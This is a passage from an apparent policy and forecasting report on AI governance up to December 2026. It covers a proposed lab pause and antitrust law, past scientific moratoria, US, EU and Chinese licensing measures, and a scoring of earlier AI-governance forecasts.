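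Amodei acknowledged that American labs acting alone could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. If Chinese developers keep going at full speed while American ones slow to a fraction s of it, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − s) months. Raschka estimates the lead at about three months for public models. With that lead, a complete American halt could last three months, a slowdown to two-thirds speed nine months, and a slowdown to nine-tenths speed two and a half years.

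These figures are probably too low, because American labs have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers also learn partly from American models, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. Even so, by Amodei's own reasoning, American labs could gain months by halting, or a few years by slowing down so slightly that it might not matter.

### Whether an agreement would be legal

Even if the labs trusted one another, they might break the law by agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US cartel law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, and the standard example is a deal among competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, a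 deal among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other labs stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is small because the labs have made no agreement with each other. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who triggers the pauses, the labs have a better defence than under a direct pact, but one lab's failed test still restricts another's output. A formal pact among the labs carries the most legal risk.

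The commitments, notices, verification and penalties that would make a pause among labs hold are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove a conspiracy. Coe and Vaynman found a similar conflict in arms control, where the inspections that deter cheating also make the inspected state more vulnerable.

Safety may not be a good defence against an antitrust suit over a pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials did not.

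Felstead published this analysis in June, and the first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of all paying users. They argue that the companies publicly agreed to slow down, which makes the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for rules. On Felstead's reasoning their case looks weak, since praising an essay is not obviously an agreement, but even a weak case gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise against discussing a slowdown in public.

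Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation among competitors before Felstead wrote, but the labs do not appear to have received any legal protection since. On 17 November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether the labs needed it.

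Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring labs to stop at defined levels of danger, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead thought this was the cleanest solution but saw no sign of it happening. Antitrust law explains only part of the labs' inaction, because it does not prevent a lab from slowing down alone, and Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin.

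### Could a few people arrange it?

In April, five months before the essay, Grace had asked why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei did not simply agree to pause. She pointed out that all four were rich, powerful and clever, and that one had been on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She thought that if the four decided on a pause, it would probably succeed, and that they could probably work out how to police it. China's leader would have to agree too, but she doubted that he was out of reach, indifferent to his country's safety or impossible to bargain with. She concluded that the four were not trying as hard as they could.

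Events in September supported part of her argument. People who had feuded for years took nine hours to endorse the same position in public, which most sceptics would not have predicted in April. The work on verification and the approach to China that she expected to follow have mostly not happened, at least in public. Her argument was about what the four could do if they tried, so their failure to do it does not refute her. But it does make her argument a poor basis for a forecast, which has to include the chance that they will not try.

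The head of a lab could sincerely put the chance of disaster at 50%, want a joint pause and keep building in the meantime. In Grace's model of two rivals, matching a rival who builds is the better choice unless that chance is above 90%. Sacks's challenge, that each lab could stop tomorrow and has not, therefore does not show that the labs don't mean what they say. Anthropic makes the same point when it writes that a pause by one lab would mainly change who is in front.

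An insincere lab would also keep developing AI and say the same things. Better evidence would be a step that has a downside for the lab and makes sense mainly if it wants a pause to happen, such as publishing the exact conditions under which it would stop, or letting outsiders verify its largest training runs. Giving access to evaluators who can publish without the lab's approval is a modest step of this kind. So Sacks's objection is too strong, but the labs have not yet done enough to disprove it.

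A more serious difficulty for Grace is that four people may be too few. With the stag hunt payoffs that Skyrms uses, each of four hunters must be about 91% sure that each of the others will cooperate. Adding Meta and one Chinese developer raises the required confidence only to about 94%, but these two are the least likely to join. Zuckerberg has already objected, and according to Berkowitz, nobody in China seems to be reconsidering in the same way. The four also have boards and investors who could overrule them. And Musk signed the 2023 letter while he was setting up a company to compete with OpenAI, so even a signature is not a very reliable sign of what someone will do.

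### Voluntary halts in science

Scientists have paused promising work before. In July 1974 eleven prominent American molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other involved genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

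The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, including a few from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976.

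The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was a striking success for coordination, but the conditions were favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people asking for the pause were the leaders of the field. They put off particular experiments instead of the whole technique, and they had planned a conference to decide what came next. Nobody yet had a product to sell, and Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. The moratorium also could not bind secret work such as the Soviet biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering.

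Bird flu researchers tried a similar pause in January 2012. Two teams had made versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and 39 flu scientists announced a 60-day pause to let governments and the public catch up. It lasted a year, until they judged that governments had had time to write their rules, though they told laboratories in the United States to wait until American rules were ready.

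The better-known American pause on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, was not really voluntary. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious, and asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exceptions. The National Institutes of Health lifted it in December 2017, after the health department had set up a review for the riskiest proposals. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so his dislike of an AI pause does not extend to all research pauses.

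| Halt | Who had to agree | How long it lasted | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small field of researchers worldwide | 7 months | Safety rules graded by risk |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012–13 | 39 scientists | A year, planned as 60 days | National rules on funding and safety |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | The US government | 3 years and 2 months | Official review of risky projects |
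| OpenAI's training, autumn 2026 | OpenAI | About 4 weeks | Stronger containment |

The longest halt needed only the funder's consent. Frontier AI labs have no common funder, and private investors pay for most of their work, which limits how well these cases serve as a reference class for forecasts about AI. The recombinant DNA moratorium is the closest match to what Amodei proposes, because competitors in different countries held back without a law requiring it. But Berg and his colleagues asked for a short delay to a few experiments, while the labs would be delaying their main product with no agreed restart date.

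## Licensing and approval of AI models

A government can bind every AI lab in its territory to a slowdown, which no lab can do to its rivals. The strongest tool for this is a licensing regime, a legal rule that forbids training or releasing certain AI models without official permission. One country can adopt such a rule without a treaty, but several of its institutions must still cooperate. In the United States, a bill normally needs a majority in the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. An agency must then have the money and skill to apply the law, and the courts must let it stand. Licensing is therefore a weakest-link problem even within a single country, because failure at any of these steps can stop the rule.

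Since 2023, the US Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and the White House has expressly ruled out mandatory licences. Yet in June 2026 the federal government drove two leading models offline and delayed the release of a third.

### How often bills become law

Members of Congress introduce more than 15,000 bills in each two-year Congress, and recently only 1% to 2% have become law. If a bill had an even chance at each of five steps (a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then the president's signature), about 3% of bills would survive. The official share slightly understates how much proposed legislation is enacted, because Congress often copies the text of small bills into large ones, such as the annual defence bill. Members also introduce many bills to make a point, without expecting them to pass.

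For a serious bill, a better reference class is the bills that a committee has approved. About one in ten bills gets that far, and very roughly one in five of those becomes law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and submit to outside audits. At one in five, about two of the eleven would become law. They have little time left, because any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

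### Drug approval after a disaster

The United States already requires approval before anyone can sell a new medicine, a rule it adopted after an untested drug killed more than 100 people, many of them children. In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had not tested the mixture for safety, because no law required it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only on a technicality, since the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none.

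A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it, and Franklin Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, nine months after the first sales. A company could still start selling a drug 60 days after filing an application unless the FDA objected. Congress required outright approval only in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Earlier, in 1901, contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis, and the following year Congress required producers of vaccines and serums to obtain a federal licence.

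These cases suggest that the chance of an approval law is low in a quiet year and much higher in the year after a disaster, especially if a bill is already waiting. But the sample is biased, because it includes only disasters that led to laws. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Connecticut. Four months later a proposal for wider background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Gun control had well-organised opponents, and a law that restrained AI would too.

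Medicines are also easier to judge than AI models. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, points out that the FDA approves discrete products with a known composition and a mechanism that scientists can test. People can use one AI model for almost anything, and new versions appear every few months, so he doubts that requiring safety tests before release would work. He also argues that no single country can control which capabilities exist worldwide, since researchers publish their methods and anyone can copy a model in seconds. Both objections concern whether approval would do much good, and they are weaker reasons to expect that Congress will not try it, since Congress acted on drugs in 1938 even though the FDA's tests were crude.

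### From the Senate hearing to the state laws

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. That September, two members of the subcommittee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a plan for an independent body to do this, but Congress did not enact it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts 2023 with the years that followed, when the federal government turned against regulation and opposed states' attempts to regulate.

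Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 without going through Congress. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold a hundred times higher than the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Companies also had to describe how they protected the finished model and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need the government's approval. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. The news site NOTUS reports that industry groups had threatened to contest the order. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to the presidency.

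Another Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

California's legislators tried to enact a stricter law, SB 1047, for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The bill did not require a licence. OpenAI, which had asked for federal licences a year earlier, opposed the bill and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Both houses passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a rule based on size could miss small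 models that were just as dangerous.

State legislators then asked less of developers, and their bills shifted from making developers liable for harm to making them publish their safety plans (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed one of these bills, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It requires large developers to explain publicly how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois had passed its own law by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper argues that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

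Three large states have adopted much the same rule without any formal agreement. Leading developers had already published their own safety plans, which helped, and the laws mostly made that existing practice mandatory. Forecasters who predicted in 2024 that states would regulate frontier AI were right, though they probably misjudged how strict the regulation would be.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill in Congress included a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December Trump signed an executive order meant to override such laws, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Koonin counts about 370 AI measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026.

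### Letters and requests in the summer of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find flaws in software. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to that announcement, most visibly among Trump's own officials. The capability alone alarmed them, although nobody had died.

The White House drafted an order that would let the government examine such models before release. PPC Land, a marketing-industry news site, reports that the draft allowed 90 days for this. Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May, saying that "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

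The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and that part of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

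Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models that were already on the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

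The department used export law, which controls what companies may send abroad. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this unprecedented. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, lawmakers who wanted a proper shutdown law complained that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

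It is hard to judge whether the directive was justified. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to the problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the directive letter, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

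On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the limits on Mythos 5. It dropped the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

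OpenAI had a similar experience before releasing GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to offer the model only to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, then examined the model, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was up to the companies.

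The official was formally right, but after seeing a rival's models go offline because of one letter, a company will probably treat a request as an order. For a few weeks, the United States had something close to an approval system, with no published criteria, deadline or right of appeal. The directive does not settle the usual forecasting question about restricted releases, because both Anthropic models were already out. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put the chance of such a restriction by 2030 at 50%.

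The companies responded by asking for a regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares three proposals that their chief executives published within five weeks. Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block model releases from the day it opens. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body overseen by the government, with reviews that would start as voluntary and could become compulsory. Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

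Self-interest could plausibly explain these positions. A written rule is easier to plan around than a letter on a Friday evening. It also binds competitors, which removes the main disadvantage of being careful, and companies that obey a law do not risk an antitrust suit. Critics cited by Axios fear that the largest labs would gain most, since they already have the lawyers and security teams needed for certification. Support from the labs makes a law more likely, but OpenAI's record in 2023 and 2024 is a reason not to count on its support for any particular bill.

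### The accord and the three bills

On 29 September the White House issued another executive order and announced an accord with leading AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. In early December its six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to deadlines. Each will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Forecasters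 will be able to check within two months whether the companies kept these promises, but a company can hire an auditor long before the audit constrains it.

Congress has moved more slowly, though faster than usual. In July the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after circulating a much longer draft. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the bill, explains that their version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the states would lose their powers at once, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build.

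The mood became more urgent in September, after the labs' chief executives had called for a slowdown. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on a bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive, with Trump still opposed to regulation.

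*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
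| Stage | Revised text, without Obernolte as a formal backer | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval needed before release | No | Yes, for advanced models | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards and the commerce secretary can block them |
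| Other features | No binding federal safety standards | Would put the administration's informal practice into law | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for harm to third parties |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing regime, like the 1962 drug law. The SAFE AI Act is closer to the 1938 law, under which a company had to show that its product was safe and the government could step in to stop it. The SAFE AI Act would also reach further into development than the other two, because officials could order a company to limit the growth of its models' capabilities and keep people in control of the research. In effect, they could forbid fully automated AI research.

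The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the summer of 2028.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Leaving those laws in place addresses the objection that Americans for Responsible Innovation made in July, but it may also lose Republican votes, because the White House asked Congress in March for a single national standard.

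All three will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will control it, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress has overridden only about 7% of ordinary vetoes in its history. Their chances over the next two years therefore depend mostly on whether Trump changes his mind, as he partly did in June, or whether supporters can attach the text to a bill he needs to sign.

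### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on AI, does not require approval of general-purpose models before release. Under the Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test such models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

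It took more than five years to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to these powers. During that time, Chatham House reports, France and Germany successfully lobbied for lighter duties on the large models, citing competitiveness. Chatham House also compares the €1 billion set aside for carrying out the Act with the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies may invest in 2026. With so little money, officials will depend heavily on what developers tell them.

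The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were due to apply in August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. A 2024 forecast that the EU would apply these rules on time would have been wrong, even though the deadline was already law.

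China comes closest to a general approval system. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, four months after the first draft. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the filing to be accepted before they launch. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone on 31 August, when the regulator accepted the first group of filings. By the end of 2024 it had accepted 302 services.

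An official standard from 2024 requires a company to write at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment and get acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Much of the test concerns political content, above all anything that might undermine the state. Models that a company keeps for internal use do not need to pass. China has solved the domestic coordination problem because one authority can impose a rule on every company. So far, though, it has done so mainly for a danger to the government rather than for the risks that worry MIRI or Anthropic.

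Whether forecasts about AI regulation were too optimistic depends heavily on whether they predicted that a government would adopt a rule, that it would enforce the rule, or that the rule would require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

| Measure | Adopted | Enforced | Permission needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | In part, until January 2025 | No |
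| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | No | No, only for exporting weights |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | In effect since January 2026 | No |
| Directive on Anthropic's models | June 2026 | Yes, for 18 days | A licence for foreign access, after release |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | OpenAI complied | In practice, though the White House denies it |
| EU rules for large general-purpose models | 2024 | Commission's powers began in August 2026 | No |
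| EU rules for high-risk uses | 2024 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Mostly companies' own checks |
| China's generative AI rules | July 2023 | Yes | Yes, for public services |
| MONITOR Act | No | No | Yes |

Democracies have adopted plenty of rules. None in the table requires by law that a developer get permission before releasing a general-purpose model.

### Executive action and legislation

Executive action has been much faster. The directive to Anthropic came ten days after Trump's order, and officials delayed GPT-5.6 without issuing any order. Few people have to agree to such measures, and the president can overrule most of them, which also makes the measures easy to undo. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement with a signature, and his own department withdrew the directive in under three weeks.

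Laws take years to pass but tend to last. California took about 19 months to go from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. The drug law of 1938 is still in force, with many amendments, and has survived presidents who disliked regulation. But a law can lose force after it passes, as the Digital Omnibus showed. The firms that had failed to stop the AI Act in 2024 had two more years to argue for delay.

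Improvised intervention made legislation more attractive to the labs, and Anthropic complained partly that the directive lacked a "statutory process". But the White House has less reason to accept a law governing how it holds back models if it can already do so with a phone call. Informal intervention also lets officials avoid responsibility, because they cannot be blamed for permitting a harmful model if they never granted permission.

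Anyone who took Altman's call for licences in May 2023 as a sign that Congress would soon pass a licensing law overestimated how easily legislators and companies would agree. Anyone who concluded from the repeal of Biden's order in January 2025 that the Trump administration would let every model through made the opposite mistake. The administration intervened 17 months later, over a capability that had not yet caused a disaster. In both cases, a forecaster would have done better to estimate the chances of a federal law and a sudden executive order separately, giving the law a low probability and the order a much higher one.

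The courts could still limit the president's power to stop a release under existing export law. If he has that power, the case for a new statute is mostly about fairness and predictability. If he lacks it, the next company that refuses to comply may win in court, and the government will have no way to require approval until Congress provides one. The suit against the June directive might have settled the question, but the department withdrew the directive 18 days after sending it, and judges usually decline to rule on withdrawn orders.

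## How AI governance forecasts have turned out

On 16 May 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus published the results of a two-day workshop it had run with the Future of Life Institute. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI or policy had estimated the chances of various laws, treaties and promises by AI companies. Most of these forecasts have deadlines that have passed or will pass this month, so they are among the few early forecasts of AI governance that anyone can now check.

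*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median answer to each question, from an average of five or six people. With five answers, the median is the middle person's number. Aldred warned that the forecasts had only "low to moderate resilience", so different people or a little more information could easily have changed them. He also described the participants as pessimistic about a US-China treaty and somewhat pessimistic about labs slowing down together.

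### The workshop's forecasts, item by item

Aldred's summary does not give full resolution criteria, so the table includes the main reason to doubt each outcome. "Opposes an AI race" means publicly adopting a stance against AI racing. An API is the interface that other software uses to access a model. The participants worried that AI agents might improve themselves by calling the models they run on.

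| Event | Deadline | Forecast | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires reports of large training runs | By 2026 | 15% | Yes, October 2023 | Trump repealed the order in January 2025 |
| US president opposes an AI race | By 2025 | 8.5% | No | None serious |
| Chinese president opposes one | By 2025 | 5% | No | Xi criticised exclusive blocs in AI, but not racing |
| Sam Altman opposes one | By 2025 | About 25% | No | Signed a warning about extinction in May 2023 that did not mention racing |
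| Demis Hassabis opposes one | By 2025 | About 25% | No | Signed the same warning |
| Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposes one | By 2025 | About 10% | No | Co-wrote a paper in March 2025 against an American crash programme for superhuman AI |
| Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, opposes one | By 2025 | About 10% | No | None serious |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposes one | By 2025 | About 10% | No | None serious |
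| US limits training compute, with no moderate AI catastrophe first | By 2025 | 10% | No | None serious |
| US limits compute | By 2027 | 15% | Not yet | Deadline could mean the end of 2027 |
| US restricts APIs to prevent self-improvement | By 2027 | 7% | Not yet | Same |
| US does that and also bans the open release of powerful models | By 2027 | 5% | Not yet | Same |
| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment | Before 2027 | 50% | Disputed | Depends on a document of May 2024 |
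| US enforces firmware that tracks how chips are used | By 2028 | 7% | Open | |
| US and China sign a treaty on transparency about large training runs | By 2030 | 16% | Open | |

"By 2025" could mean before 2025 began or before it ended. Among the forecasts already due, only Schmidt's result could change depending on which meaning is used. Altman did speak of a "need" to slow AI, according to Axios, but not until July 2026, and Hassabis endorsed a slowdown that September.

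Nine of the forecasts have an outcome. The participants gave these events an average probability of 13.2%, and one of the nine (11.1%) happened, so they were very close to right on average. Their Brier score was 0.100, slightly better than the 0.111 from answering 0% every time and slightly worse than the 0.099 from answering 11% every time. They were poor at predicting which event would happen, since they thought Altman or Hassabis was more likely to turn against racing than the government was to require reports, which was the event that happened.

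These results are fragile, because a different reading of one item can reverse the conclusion.

| Reading | Forecasts | Average forecast | Happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 9 | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0.100 |
| The repealed reporting rule counts as a failure | 9 | 13.2% | 0% | 0.022 |
| Schmidt's paper counts as opposing a race | 9 | 13.2% | 22.2% | 0.189 |
| Four forecasts due this month added, all failing | 13 | 15.0% | 7.7% | 0.091 |
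| Same four added, with the labs' joint commitment counted as met | 13 | 15.0% | 15.4% | 0.091 |

The last two rows have the same Brier score because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the total whatever happens.

The dispute over the joint commitment is about a promise made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Read literally, that is a joint commitment to constrain development or deployment, so the forecast came true a little over a year after the workshop. But each company set its own thresholds, and the promise did not visibly slow anyone down.

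Metaculus ran a narrower version of the question for the public, on whether three or more frontier AI labs would issue a joint statement about constraining capabilities before 2026 (*Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, 2023). A year after the Seoul summit, 58 forecasters still put the chance at 10%, so they evidently did not think the summit had settled it. A copy under the same title on Manifold, where people bet with play money, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the labs that counted in 2023.

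In 2026, AI labs came close to a joint commitment to slow down, but they seem to have committed jointly only to precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July staff statement within hours (Fortune, 2026), but they were only two labs, and the statement promised no restraint. The heads of four labs backed a slowdown in September, but in separate posts. The six companies that agreed to deadlines this month under the White House accord promised auditors and technical controls, which could generously be called a constraint on deployment.

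The nine resolved forecasts also provide little evidence about coordination, however they are read. Seven are about whether one person would make a public statement. The reporting requirement needed only a president's signature, and only the joint commitment and the treaty with China require rivals to act together. The participants' clearest error was to underestimate what a single government would do. Biden imposed the reporting requirement less than six months after the results came out.

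They also underestimated AI progress. They gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, but several companies had released downloadable models that good by the end of 2024.

### Larger crowds

Metaculus's public questions have more participants and stricter wording. Metaculus's *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be* is a question about whether the United States and China will sign such a treaty. In January 2025, its 19 forecasters put the chance at 35% before 2030, 59% before 2035 and 71% before 2040. By October 2025, Metaculus's *Forecasting AI Futures* had 26 forecasters on the same question, and the figures had fallen to 26%, 40% and 50%. With less time remaining, the 2030 figure would have fallen to about 31% even if the yearly chance of a treaty had stayed the same. The other five points reflect greater pessimism or a different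 group of forecasters.

Signing such a treaty would not make both countries party to it, which normally requires ratification. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 20% chance for 2030 in October 2024, 19% in July 2025 and 16% that October, when 22 people had answered. A gap of ten points between signing and joining is reasonable, given that the United States signed SALT II and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and ratified neither. These forecasts came before the 2026 summits, and the dialogue Trump and Xi have since set up is not a treaty. SALT I took two and a half years from first meeting to signature, so a treaty before 2030 is possible but would need real negotiations to begin soon.

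Forecasters did best on the European Union's AI Act. In *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021), Metaculus users' final estimate was 30 May 2024, nine days after the Act passed. In *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), 92 people gave a 99% chance that it would, and it did. On Good Judgment Open (2023), another forecasting site, 40 people gave a 16% chance that the Act would be published before 25 May 2024, and it was published that July. By the time of these final forecasts, the EU's institutions had settled most of the text, so the remaining uncertainty was about procedure.

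On a forecasting site run by the think tank RAND, 80 people gave a 1% chance that the U.S. and China would set up a regular dialogue covering emerging technologies by the end of June 2022 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment*, 2022). The table adds other questions with a published forecast and a known outcome, but it is not a random sample.

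| Event | Deadline | Site | Forecast | People | Outcome |
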